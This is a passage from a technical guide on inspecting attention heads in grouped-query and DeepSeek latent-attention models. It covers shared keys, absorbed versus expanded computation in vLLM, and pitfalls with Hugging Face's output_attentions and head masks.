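Heads A and B use the same keys, but head A attends to what followed the earlier "Aunt" and head B attends to the two occurrences of "Aunt".

Sharing keys and values still constrains the heads in a group. If two tokens have identical keys, no head in the group can give them different weights. Each head's output is also a weighted average of the same value vectors, so the outputs can differ only in how much weight each token gets.

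Attention patterns may affect a model's performance more than the variety of keys does. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) compared configurations of a 1.2-billion-parameter model and found that adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of KV heads, although both add the same number of parameters. The paper suggests that this is because more query heads let a model capture more patterns of dependency between tokens.

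### The two weight products

Researchers who study circuits (groups of components that together produce a behavior) often multiply a head's weights together in pairs. The query-key product determines which tokens a head attends to, and the value-output product determines what it writes when it attends to a token. For query head *h* in group *g*, they are

$$W_{QK}^{h}=W_Q^{h}\,\underbrace{\left(W_K^{g}\right)^{\top}}_{\text{shared}},\qquad W_{OV}^{h}=\underbrace{W_V^{g}}_{\text{shared}}\;W_O^{h}$$

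In both products, the shared factor acts on the token being read. The head's own factors determine which keys it attends to and where its output goes in the residual stream.

Each product is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, but its rank is at most 128 because it passes through a vector of 128 numbers. Four heads with separate key weights could match on up to 512 directions in the vector of the token they read, whereas four heads in one group are limited to the same 128. The same limit applies to what they copy. Similarity between products within a group is therefore partly a result of the architecture, and is weak evidence that the heads learned similar jobs.

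The query-key product also leaves out the rotation that encodes position. Yang and colleagues ranked heads using this product alone and got nearly the same ranking when they included the rotation.

### Changing a shared key

Suppose a researcher replaces the key for "Sally" with (1, 1, 0, 1), perhaps taken from a run on a different prompt. Head A's score for "Sally" falls from 2 to 1 and its weight from 0.665 to 0.422. Head B's score rises from 0 to 2 and its weight from 0.063 to 0.333. If the model's answer changes, the researcher cannot tell from this experiment which head was responsible. In Llama 3.1 8B, four heads share each key, so there would be four candidates.

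In general, adding a vector δ to the key of token *j* changes the score for query token *i* in head *h* by

$$\Delta s_{ij}^{h}=\frac{q_i^{h}\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The edit leaves a head's score unchanged only if the head's query is at right angles to δ. For example, changing the key to (1, 1, 0, 0) lowers head A's score to 1 and leaves head B's at 0. Such an edit is easy to find for one query token, because keeping the other three heads' scores fixed puts only three conditions on the 128 numbers in δ. But every later token has its own queries and adds three more conditions, so after about 43 tokens there may be no such edit left.

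To change a key for one head alone, the software can give each of the four heads its own copy of the shared keys and edit only that head's copy. The TransformerLens library, which a later section covers, has an option for this. Copying the keys raises the memory for one layer's keys at 16,384 tokens from 34 to 134 megabytes, which is manageable, and a fused kernel can still process the copies as ordinary multi-head attention.

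Editing one head's copy of a key puts the model in a state it cannot reach by itself. Whatever the prompt, all four heads receive the same key for a token, because the model computes it once from one residual-stream vector. Editing one copy is still a reasonable way to find out which head uses the information in a key, but finding out what the model would do if the token really had a different key requires changing the shared key.

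The copies are not strictly necessary, because changing a key for one head has the same effect as changing one column of that head's scores. A function like FlashAttention-4's `score_mod` could in principle add the required amounts to those scores inside the kernel.

Gradients combine in the same way. The gradient of a loss with respect to a shared key is a sum over the group:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k_j}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{group}}\;\sum_{i\ge j}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}^{h}}\;q_i^{h}$$

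Some methods multiply this gradient by a proposed change to estimate the change's effect without running the model again. When heads share a key, their effects can cancel out in this estimate. Suppose each unit added to head A's score for "Sally" raises the model's preference for the right answer by 0.4, and each unit added to head B's raises it by 0.2. Replacing the key with (1, 1, 0, 1) lowers head A's score by 1 and raises head B's by 2, so the estimated effect is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, even though both heads affect the preference. If each head has its own copy of the key, the backward pass returns four gradients, which add up to the original one.

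Editing the shared values also affects every head in the group, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out. Deleting a token's entry from the cache does too, and *PeekKV* notes that this frees memory only if no head in the group needs the entry.

### How alike are the heads in a group?

There is little direct evidence. In the most relevant study, *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 50,000 tokens of ordinary text. They measured each head's activity at each token as the length of the vector the head added to the residual stream. They then removed the part of this activity that followed the length of the residual-stream vector itself, which affects every head, and correlated what remained between heads.

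The average strength of the correlation was 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads of the same layer in different groups. An algorithm that clustered heads by activity, without knowing the groups, put an average of 79.5% of a group's heads (about 3.2 out of 4) in the same cluster. When Li and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer, the figure was 68.5% (about 2.7 out of 4).

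Heads in a group tend to be active together, but the correlation is not very strong. A correlation of 0.36 means one head's activity accounts for about 13% of the variation in another's. Some of the correlation may come from the shared values, since a token with a large value vector makes a large contribution to any head that attends to it. The measure also ignores where the heads attend and what they write. Heads A and B could be active on the same tokens and still have the patterns in the table above.

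Li and colleagues also compared weights by measuring how strongly each earlier head's output could feed into a later head's queries, keys or values. Heads in the same group had nearly identical profiles for keys and values (cosine similarities of 0.997 and 0.995), as expected from their shared weights. For queries, the similarity was 0.981 within groups and 0.958 between them. They regard this difference as non-trivial, but their query measure uses the full query-key product, which includes the shared key weights.

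*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) compared head outputs with value vectors at the same token in three grouped-query models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 14 query heads and 2 KV heads per layer, the cosine similarity between a head's output and its own group's value was 0.24 above a baseline taken from earlier tokens, while the similarity with the neighboring group's value was 0.19 below it. The other two models showed the same contrast. This confirms that groups carry different material, but it doesn't measure how much the heads within one group differ.

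Heads in different groups may also broadly agree on which parts of a prompt are important. *ProxyAttn* (2025) used a few representative heads to decide which parts of a 128,000-token prompt the others should attend to. One representative was enough for all 32 heads of a Llama model, while a Qwen model with seven query heads per KV head needed about four. However, heads that agree on which parts are important can still give very different weights to the tokens within them.

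A more direct test would compare the attention patterns within and between groups. It would not need a long prompt, and at 1,024 tokens, all of Llama 3.1 8B's patterns take up only 2.1 gigabytes.

### Finding specialized heads

Researchers have still found individual heads with recognizable functions in models whose heads share keys and values. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) surveyed all 208 query heads of Gemma-2-2B, a grouped-query model. The strongest induction head, in layer 15, scored 0.94 on a test of induction behavior.

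Several other studies looked for retrieval heads, which find a particular piece of information in a long text. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested each of the 448 query heads in Qwen3-1.7B separately. They replaced the head's output with its output on a prompt that contained a different answer, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Only 29 heads, about 6.5%, had an effect of 1% or more. Removing the top few destroyed the model's ability to retrieve the answer, while removing the same number of random heads did little harm. The important heads were spread across many layers, usually next to heads that the model could do without. In most layers, at least one pair of heads produced almost unrelated outputs. Tan and colleagues did not break these results down by KV group.

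*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) also found that few query heads in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models had high retrieval scores, and that nearly all of those heads were in the second half of the network. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) mapped scores in six grouped-query models by layer and KV group. It describes scores within a group as correlated because the heads share keys and values, and it found that the top-scoring groups were spread across KV positions roughly as expected by chance.

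Yang and colleagues scored each group of heads by measuring how far a few directions dominate each head's query-key product, then averaging over the group. Heads with a few dominant directions tend to attend to distant text. To test the scores, they hid a passkey in prompts of 32,000 tokens and restricted more and more of Llama 3.1 8B's KV heads to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the highest-scoring groups, and barely changed when they started with the lowest-scoring ones. This shows which groups the model needs, but a group's average can be low even if one of its four heads is a retrieval head, because the other three may attend only to nearby text.

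The difference between a head and a group also affects a broader claim by Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in fewer heads and so makes large models easier to study. He compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention. One task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. If Mary and John visit a shop and John gives away a mango, the right answer is Mary. Disabling a single head did at least 80% of the possible damage in every Qwen model, whereas reaching that level in the Pythia models took two to five heads. On repeated random tokens, it took two to six heads in the Qwen models and 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models.

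But these counts measure different things. Venkatesh notes that disabling a KV head disables every query head that uses it. In each Qwen model, the five top-ranked heads on the sentence task all belong to one group, as one would expect if each "head" he disabled was a whole group of six or seven. Disabling six such "heads" in Qwen2.5-7B could remove from 7 to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. A fair comparison would disable one query head's output at a time, as Tan and colleagues did, in two models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values.

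## DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention: keys and values that may never be formed

Grouped-query attention still caches ordinary keys and values, though several heads share each one. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, instead caches one short latent vector per token in each layer. The model can derive a separate key and value for every head from this vector. During text generation, however, the software usually skips that step and computes attention directly from the latent vectors, so there are no per-head keys for a researcher to inspect.

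### From one latent vector to 128 keys

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations. If $h_t$ is the vector that enters the attention layer at token *t*, the model computes

$$c_t=W^{DKV}h_t,\qquad k^C_{t,i}=W^{UK}_i c_t,\qquad v_{t,i}=W^{UV}_i c_t$$

The first matrix compresses 7,168 numbers into a latent vector $c_t$ of 512 numbers. Each of the 128 heads has its own two matrices, which expand the latent vector into a key and a value of 128 numbers each. Two heads can therefore have quite different keys for the same token, whereas heads in the same group of a grouped-query model share one key.

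The expanded key contains no rotation for position. For that, the layer computes a second, shorter key of 64 numbers, $k^R_t=\text{RoPE}(W^{KR}h_t)$, where RoPE is the rotation by position that many models apply to whole keys. All 128 heads share this position key. On the query side, the layer compresses $h_t$ to 1,536 numbers and expands the result into 128 content numbers ($q^C$) and 64 rotated numbers ($q^R$) for each head. The score of head *i* for query token *t* and earlier token *j* is

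$$s^{\,i}_{tj}=\frac{q^C_{t,i}\cdot k^C_{j,i}+q^R_{t,i}\cdot k^R_j}{\sqrt{128+64}}$$

Every attention score is thus the sum of two parts that a researcher can compute separately. The first part contains no rotation. The second depends on the token's content as well as its position, because the model derives the position key from the token's own vector.

### What the cache holds

The cache needs only the latent vector and the position key, which come to 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token and layer. Ordinary multi-head attention with the same heads would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768, about 57 times as many. The table compares cache sizes for three designs across DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number.

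| Design | Numbers per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 128 heads | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 KV heads | 2,048 | 250 KB | 33 GB |
| Latent (actual) | 576 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |

*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the same 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 192 to 328 kilobytes for the grouped-query models it examines. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, yet its cache per token is about half the size of Llama 3.1 8B's. DeepSeek reports quality comparable to multi-head attention.

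Latent attention shrinks the cache but not the attention patterns. DeepSeek-V3 has 7,808 heads across all its layers. At 16,384 tokens, the patterns of a single layer would take up 69 gigabytes, while that layer's cache takes up 19 megabytes.

### The absorbed form

To score a cached token, a head seems to need that token's key, and so the engine would have to expand the latent vector first. Matrix multiplication lets it move the expansion to the other side of the product:

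$$q^{\top}\left(W^{UK}_i c_j\right)=\left(W^{UK\,\top}_i q\right)^{\top}c_j$$

The left side expands the latent vector of every earlier token. The right side transforms the query once, from 128 numbers to 512, and compares the result with the latent vectors as they are. Engineers say that the query has "absorbed" the key matrix. The values allow the same step, because the head output is a weighted sum and the same matrix multiplies every term:

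$$\sum_j w_{tj}\,W^{UV}_i c_j=W^{UV}_i\sum_j w_{tj}\,c_j$$

The kernel adds up latent vectors, and a single multiplication afterwards turns the sum into the head output.

The head from the "Aunt Sally Aunt" example can serve as a check. Suppose the model stores latent vectors of three numbers, (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), there is no position key, and the head's two matrices are

$$W^{UK}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&-1\\1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{UV}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&2\\0&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

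Expanding the latent vectors gives the same keys as before, (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and the same values, (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The absorbed form computes the head output without forming these keys or values. The query (2, 0, 2, 0) becomes (2, 2, −2), and its products with the three latent vectors are again 2, 4 and 0, so the weights are still 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The weighted sum of the latent vectors is (0.910, 0.755, 0.090), and multiplying it by $W^{UV}$ gives (0.335, 1.420), the same head output as in the first section.

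This rearrangement is also the reason for the separate position key. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the rotation does not combine directly with this kind of compression. If the model rotated the expanded keys, the content product would become

$$q^{\top}R_{j-t}\,W^{UK}_i c_j$$

where $R_{j-t}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. It stands between the query and $W^{UK}_i$, so the engine would need a different transformed query for every distance, or would have to expand all the keys after all. Confining the rotation to 64 extra numbers leaves the other part of the score free to be rearranged.

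### Why serving engines use both forms

vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, implements both. The documentation of vLLM's *MLA Common Components* calls the expanded form "compute friendly" and uses it for prefill. It calls the absorbed form "data-movement friendly" and uses it for decode.

With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, expanding one token's latent vector into keys and values for all heads takes 16.8 million multiplications per layer. Doing this for 16,384 cached tokens at every decode step would take 275 billion multiplications per layer for each new token. The absorbed form takes about 2.3 billion, and the GPU reads 19 megabytes of cache instead of handling a gigabyte of expanded keys and values.

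In prefill, thousands of queries share each expanded key. After expansion, a head needs 192 multiplications to score a token and 128 to add its value, 320 in total. The absorbed form needs 576 and 512, or 1,088, because its vectors are longer. By this count, expanding a long context reduces the total number of multiplications once about 170 new tokens use it. vLLM chooses the form by whether its scheduler has labeled a request prefill or decode, without calculating such a threshold, and its developers write in a code comment that they should probably tune this. When a batch contains both kinds of request, the same layer runs both forms in the same step.

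Expanded keys for a long context can also exhaust GPU memory. When a new stretch of prompt follows a cached context, vLLM therefore expands the context one chunk at a time, runs attention on each chunk and merges the results. Merging requires each chunk's log-sum-exp, so these runs output it, although ordinary text generation usually doesn't. A chunk's log-sum-exp, $L_{\text{chunk}}$, covers only that chunk's tokens, so weights recovered from it must be multiplied by $e^{L_{\text{chunk}}-L}$, where $L$ is the log-sum-exp over all the chunks.

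The absorbed form has variants. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, compared orders of multiplication in a simulator for single-request decode. Multiplying each head's query and key matrices together in advance saves arithmetic but requires loading a matrix three times as large as the two separate ones. Recomputing that product at each step and keeping it on the chip gave the highest throughput on most of the hardware they modeled. In either case, the engine computes the 512-number transformed query directly from the compressed query, so the head's ordinary content query never exists. They also recommend combining the value matrix with the output projection, which would remove the 128-number head output. vLLM's documented method combines neither pair of matrices, so the content query and the head output both remain available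 there.

### What a hook finds in each form

| | Expanded form (prefill) | Absorbed form (decode) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 192 numbers per head | 192 per head, then 576 after the transformation |
| Key | 192 numbers per head | none per head, only a shared latent vector and position key |
| Value | 128 numbers per head | none per head, only the shared latent vector |
| Attention pattern | inside the kernel | inside the kernel |
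| Kernel's result | the head output, 128 numbers | a weighted sum of latent vectors, 512 numbers per head |

Every head still has a well-defined attention pattern and output in both forms. The pattern is as hard to get as with any fused kernel. A hook directly after the kernel captures the head output in prefill, but in decode it captures vectors of the wrong size and has to be placed after the multiplication by $W^{UV}$ instead.

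Some hooks fail silently. vLLM keeps the matrices $W^{UK}$ and $W^{UV}$ together in a module called `kv_b_proj`. In prefill the engine runs the latent vectors through this module, so a hook on it catches every head's keys and values. In decode the engine multiplies by the two matrices separately, and the same hook should catch nothing. (TransformerLens, which a later section covers, has hooks of its own for latent attention.)

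A researcher who wants keys during decode can compute them by multiplying the cached latent vectors by $W^{UK}_i$ for each head. Attention weights don't require this step, because the transformed query and the latent vector give the same score. Computing the attention weights for one query at 16,384 tokens, in every head of DeepSeek-V3, takes 74 billion multiplications, and the weights occupy 256 megabytes.

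Such a calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, although the vectors in the absorbed form have 576 numbers, the scores must still be divided by $\sqrt{192}$, or about 13.9. Dividing by $\sqrt{576}$, or 24, would make every attention pattern too flat. DeepSeek's training for long prompts introduced a further scaling factor, so it is safest to copy the scale that the engine passes to the kernel. Second, DeepSeek-V3 normalizes the latent vector after compressing it, a step that the equations above leave out. vLLM caches the normalized vector, but a hook placed right after the compression captures the vector before normalization.

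The weights are as accessible as in any other model. Without the position part, the query-key product of head *i* is

$$W^{i}_{QK}=\left(W^{UQ}_i W^{DQ}\right)^{\top}W^{UK}_i\,W^{DKV}$$

where $W^{DQ}$ compresses the query and $W^{UQ}_i$ expands it. Because the model normalizes both compressed vectors, this product gives the content part of a score only up to a positive factor for each token (and after the learned scales of the normalization have been multiplied in). All 128 heads read earlier tokens through the same $W^{DKV}$. What their content keys and values pick up can therefore depend on at most 512 directions in a vector of 7,168 numbers.

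### Changing a latent vector

Changing a latent vector in DeepSeek-V3 affects the keys and values of 128 heads, whereas changing a shared key in Llama 3.1 8B affects four heads.

Suppose a researcher replaces the latent vector for "Sally", (1, 1, 0), with that of the first "Aunt", (1, 0, 0). The key for "Sally" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and its value becomes (1, 0). These are the effects on the last token's row, next to what either change would do alone:

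| Change | Weight on "Sally" | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | (0.335, 1.420) |
| Key only | 0.422 | (0.578, 1.000) |
| Value only | 0.665 | (1.000, 0.090) |
| Latent vector | 0.422 | (1.000, 0.155) |

An experiment that changes the latent vector cannot tell whether the head attended to something else or received different content from the same place.

Even a carefully chosen change to the latent vector can rarely affect one head alone. Leaving the keys of the other 127 heads unchanged would require meeting 127 × 128 = 16,256 conditions with only 512 numbers, which is normally impossible. Keeping only their scores fixed takes 127 conditions per query token, so after about four query tokens there may be no change that works. In Llama 3.1 8B, that limit came after about 43 query tokens.

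In the expanded form, each head has its own key, so a researcher can edit one head's key without first making copies, which grouped-query attention would require. But the edit lasts only as long as the expanded keys. When decode begins, the engine goes back to the unedited latent vectors in the cache, and new tokens attend to the original key. An edit to the cached latent vector persists, but it affects every head. As with grouped-query attention, the researcher can instead adjust one head's scores directly, in this case at every decode step.

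### Rounding

The expanded and absorbed forms are equal in exact arithmetic, but they round different intermediate values. The expanded form rounds the keys and values after expansion, while the absorbed form rounds the transformed query and the sum of latent vectors.

In a small example of the effect, the latent vector is (1, 1/256), the key matrix adds the vector's two numbers, and the query is 8. The key is 1.0039, which bfloat16 rounds to 1, so the expanded form gives a product of 8. In the absorbed form, the transformed query is (8, 8), and its product with the latent vector is 8 + 0.031 = 8.031 if the kernel adds in 32 bits. The absorbed form is more accurate here, but with other numbers, rounding the transformed query can cause more error than rounding the key.

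Researchers often study generated text by feeding the finished answer back to the model as a prompt and recording what the heads do. The model produced the answer with the absorbed form, but the second run processes it with the expanded form. The numerical differences should be about as small as those between two ordinary kernels, though published measurements are hard to find. They grow if the engine stores its cache in 8 bits, as vLLM can, because decode then reads a rounded latent vector for every earlier token, whereas prefill can use the unrounded vectors of the tokens it is processing. A faithful recomputation has to use the stored latent vectors from the cache in the absorbed form.

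### A study of a small model

Few studies examine what heads do under latent attention. To study this, Dhruvil S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a model with 114 million parameters, 24 layers of 8 heads, and latent vectors of 128 numbers. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tested it only on such stories. According to their equations, each head has its own position key, whereas DeepSeek's heads share one.

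They scored all 192 heads on 50 passages of 64 tokens and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. They argue that these heads cluster because they need coordinated keys and values, which are easiest to obtain from a single layer's latent vectors. This is not convincing as it stands, because each layer computes its own latent vectors, and induction heads in another layer could use that layer's vectors equally well. They also did not train a multi-head model on the same data, which would show whether the clustering is related to latent attention. The induction scores are also low, from 0.19 to 0.25, while the best previous-token heads (heads that attend to the token just before) scored 0.95 to 0.97 on their own measure. The test used stories, where repeated names and phrases can attract attention for many reasons, instead of the repeated random tokens that Olsson and colleagues used to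 define induction heads. It also did not check for copying.

Dhruvil S and colleagues also estimated how much of the latent vector the model needs. For each layer's compression matrix $W^{DKV}$, they counted how many singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) make up 99% of the total squared strength. The count averaged 58.8 out of 128, or 46%, and ranged from 44 in layer 6 to 88 in layer 15. The paper describes this as using 46% of the capacity, but the count measures the weights, not the latent vectors that the model produces on real text. A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the incoming vectors are large along it, or if a head's key matrix amplifies it. The count also depends heavily on the threshold, since 17 directions make up 90%. The researchers suggest giving less important layers shorter latent vectors, which they estimate would save another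 30% of the cache, but they did not build such a model.

To find out what the latent vectors contain, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property of the token from the vector. These are the accuracies at layer 12:

| Property | Latent vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token a character in the story? | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
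| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the passage (16 ranges) | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Which token comes next | 19.7% | 40.1% |

They conclude that the latent vector is a "content-only" representation that discards position, but the figures do not support this. On a validation set of about 2,560 tokens, the probe picked the correct one of 16 position ranges 3.5 times as often as chance (6.25%). The residual stream itself yielded only 37.2%, so the latent vector kept about half of the residual stream's advantage over chance. A more complex classifier might extract more. The result for characters is weak evidence, because most words in a story do not name a character and a probe that always answered "no" might also do well. The table does show that compression loses some detail about the current token and more about the next one.

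The latent vectors therefore contain some position information, though less than the residual stream, so editing one may also change how a head responds to position. Researchers could test more directly how the model separates content from position by computing how much the content and position parts of the score each contribute to a head's highest scores. If the separation is as clean as the paper argues, previous-token heads should depend almost entirely on the position part.

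The last experiment looked for the layers whose latent vectors matter most. Dhruvil S and colleagues added noise to the first few tokens, measured how far the latent vectors moved in each layer, and multiplied this by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 scored highest, and layer 12 scored half as much. But the drop in probability is the same for every layer, so the differences between layers reflect only how far the latent vectors moved. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is correlational. A causal test would put one layer's clean latent vector back into the noisy run and check whether the prediction recovered. They also acknowledge that the results come from one training run of one model, which is more than 5,800 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. At most, the results supply hypotheses to test on larger models.

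### Which models use latent attention now

The researcher Sebastian Raschka keeps a catalog of model designs, and his *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists 96 of 138 entries under grouped-query attention and its close relatives.

Several recent large models use latent attention, often combined with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small scoring network picks a limited number of earlier tokens for each query and the heads ignore the rest. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists this combination for GLM-5.4, a model with about 750 billion parameters, dated November 23, 2026. vLLM's sparse code supports only the absorbed form, so it never forms per-head keys for these models, even in prefill. GLM-5.4 also passes each token through 28 of its 78 layers twice, so a hook on one of those layers has to distinguish two patterns for the same head. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026,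 had latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, its successor K3.1 Pro, released in November, replaced these layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

Developers can also convert an existing grouped-query model to latent attention, and Geens and Verhelst cite two 2025 papers on this, *TransMLA* and *Towards Economical Inference*. In principle, a grouped-query model already fits the scheme. Llama 3.1 8B's eight keys and eight values per token can be treated as a latent vector of 2,048 numbers, which is expanded by copying the right key and value to each head. Saving memory requires a shorter vector, which can only approximate the original keys and values. The rotation also needs separate treatment because Llama applies it to whole keys. Heads that researchers identified in the original model would therefore need testing again after conversion.

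### What DeepSeek has changed since

DeepSeek's newest models no longer use latent attention in its V3 form. The company released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September. The latest model in DeepSeek's product news, which runs to November 13, is an October 17 update of V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026).

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two related kinds of attention that alternate between layers. Both merge the vectors of several neighboring tokens into one stored entry, which serves as the key and the value for every head. No matrices expand this entry, so per-head keys don't exist even in the model's mathematical definition. One kind merges fewer tokens and lets each query attend only to a selection of entries, while the other merges many more and lets each query attend to all of them. Each layer also keeps unmerged entries for the most recent tokens. Raschka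 describes the combination as "MLA-style", since the entries are still compact vectors that all heads share.

The main change for anyone reading attention patterns is that each column outside the window of recent tokens stands for a merged group of tokens rather than one token. A head's weight on a group does not split into one weight per token, because the model mixes the tokens separately for each number in the group's entry, and a token may dominate some numbers and hardly affect others. A researcher can still compute what each token contributed to the head output, but each contribution is a vector.

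Two smaller changes affect the methods from earlier sections. First, each head has a learned number *z* whose exponential is added to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real entries sum to less than one. The check on recovered weights then has to include the missing share, $e^{z-L}$, where *L* is the logarithm of the full denominator. Second, the rotated entry also serves as the value, so the model has to rotate part of each head's output back after the kernel finishes. A hook that reads the output before this step gets a vector that still carries the tokens' absolute positions.

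V4.1-Flash shares entries between layers as well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the part of the cache that grows with the prompt takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/79 of DeepSeek-V3's. Some layers compute their own merged entries, and others apply their own queries to an earlier layer's entries. Changing one stored entry can therefore alter every head in several layers. The model stores these entries in 4-bit precision, so a tool that recomputes scores from unrounded vectors would miss the effect of this rounding, which is much coarser than bfloat16's.

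The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers compute their merged entries from the output of layer 20. Most prompt tokens therefore don't need to pass through the upper layers, and during prefill the engine sends only the last window of the prompt through them. For earlier prompt tokens, the heads in those layers have no queries, attention pattern rows or outputs for a hook to capture.

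## Hugging Face Transformers and nnterp: switching to slower attention code

The most common way to see an attention pattern is to stop using the fused kernel. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, contains code for most models with downloadable weights and lets the user choose which attention function a model calls. The usual default is SDPA, PyTorch's built-in attention function, which runs a fused kernel where it can. Loading a model with `attn_implementation="eager"` selects the plain, unfused version. Running the model with `output_attentions=True` returns one table per layer, with a pattern for every query head.

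According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, `set_attn_implementation` switches a loaded model from one kind of attention to another, so the model no longer has to be reloaded. This should also let a researcher combine fused and eager attention efficiently. They can process all but the last token of a long prompt with the fused kernel, keep the KV cache, switch to eager attention and then run the last token with `output_attentions=True`. Eager attention then computes only one row per head, which comes to 34 megabytes for all of Llama 3.1 8B at 16,384 tokens. Nearly all the keys used to compute that row come from the fused run. This method doesn't produce the rows for earlier tokens.

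### What `output_attentions` returns under fused code

A fused kernel has no attention pattern to return, and Transformers has handled this in different ways over the years. In December 2023, *Fix SDPA dispatch & make SDPA CI compatible with torch<2.1.1* (fxmarty, 2023) settled how the library picks an attention function. Models that supported SDPA would use it automatically. If SDPA was unavailable, the library would fall back to eager attention, or stop with an error if the user had explicitly requested SDPA.

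Hugging Face's guide to SDPA describes a similar fallback for `output_attentions=True`, with a warning that the slower eager code will run instead. The user gets the attention pattern, but only the warning shows that the model has changed its attention code. In January 2025, gante (2025) proposed dropping the warning when PyTorch compiles the model, because the warning was breaking some calls that asked for attention patterns. The project closed that proposal.

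Other releases returned no attention weights. In the forum thread *Attentions not returned from transformers ViT model when using output_attentions=True*, a user of an image model got a tuple of twelve `None` values, one per layer. Another post linked the problem to version 4.41, and requesting eager attention solved it. Some releases instead raise an error if the user sets `output_attentions=True` while SDPA is active.

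Even eager attention can fail to return attention patterns. Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* corrected a bug in Transformers version 5 that affected CLIP, a model that links images and text. Two CLIP modules left the patterns out of their return values, so users got `None` whichever attention function they chose.

The latest release listed in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) is version 5.22.0, from October 29, 2026. In version 5, an attention function returns the head outputs and, optionally, the weights. A fused function can return only the head outputs, so the most likely result of requesting weights from one is now `None` for each layer. The documentation is unclear on this, since the SDPA guide describes a fallback and *Attention backends* does not mention `output_attentions`. Code that has to work across versions should request eager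 attention by name and stop if any layer returns `None`.

### A fallback without a causal mask

In 2024 the fallback produced incorrect attention patterns that looked normal. When every prompt in a batch has the same length, there is no padding to mask, and SDPA can block later tokens without a mask table. The Llama code therefore passed no mask. But with `output_attentions=True`, the layer switched to eager attention, which blocks only the positions marked in a mask table, so every token could attend to the tokens after it.

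In the "Aunt Sally Aunt" example, the query for "Sally" is (0, 2, 0, 0), and its row changes as follows:

| Row for "Sally" | "Aunt" (1st) | "Sally" | "Aunt" (2nd) | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mask | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 | (0.269, 1.462) |
| Without it | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 | (0.578, 1.267) |

Both rows sum to one, so checking the sums would not reveal the error. The last token's row is correct in the first layer, because the last token may attend to everything before it. From the second layer on, even that row is wrong, because the earlier tokens' vectors already contain information from tokens that come after them. The model's predictions change too. During decode the missing mask has no effect, because there are no later tokens to block, but the cache still holds the keys and values from the faulty prefill.

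Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* made the library build the causal mask whenever a user requests attention patterns. It also fixed the Cohere, Gemma, DBRX, OLMo and JetMoE models and added tests that compare SDPA's outputs with eager attention's. Anyone with patterns saved from an affected version can find the error by looking for nonzero weights above the diagonal.

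The same kind of mistake is still possible in version 5, which lets users register their own attention functions. Such a function could call SDPA for the head outputs and separately compute the weights of two or three chosen heads. But Hugging Face warns that the user must also register a mask function under the same name. Otherwise, Transformers passes no mask, and the causal constraint can disappear without an error.

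### Head masks that have no effect

Some models in Transformers accepted an argument called `head_mask`, with a one for each head to keep and a zero for each head to switch off. The model multiplied each head's attention weights by its mask value, but a fused kernel never exposes those weights. The documentation of more than a dozen models, including OPT and Whisper, therefore carried a note that every attention function except eager ignored the argument. A researcher who missed the note and tried to switch off heads one at a time under SDPA would have seen no change in the model's output, whichever head they chose.

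The documentation was also inconsistent. The SDPA guide stated that using `head_mask` would trigger a warning and a switch to eager attention, while the model pages stated that the argument was ignored. Hugging Face has since deleted both statements, probably because it removed the argument. Its *release notes* (2026) for version 5.0 mention dropping some features that only a few old models supported.

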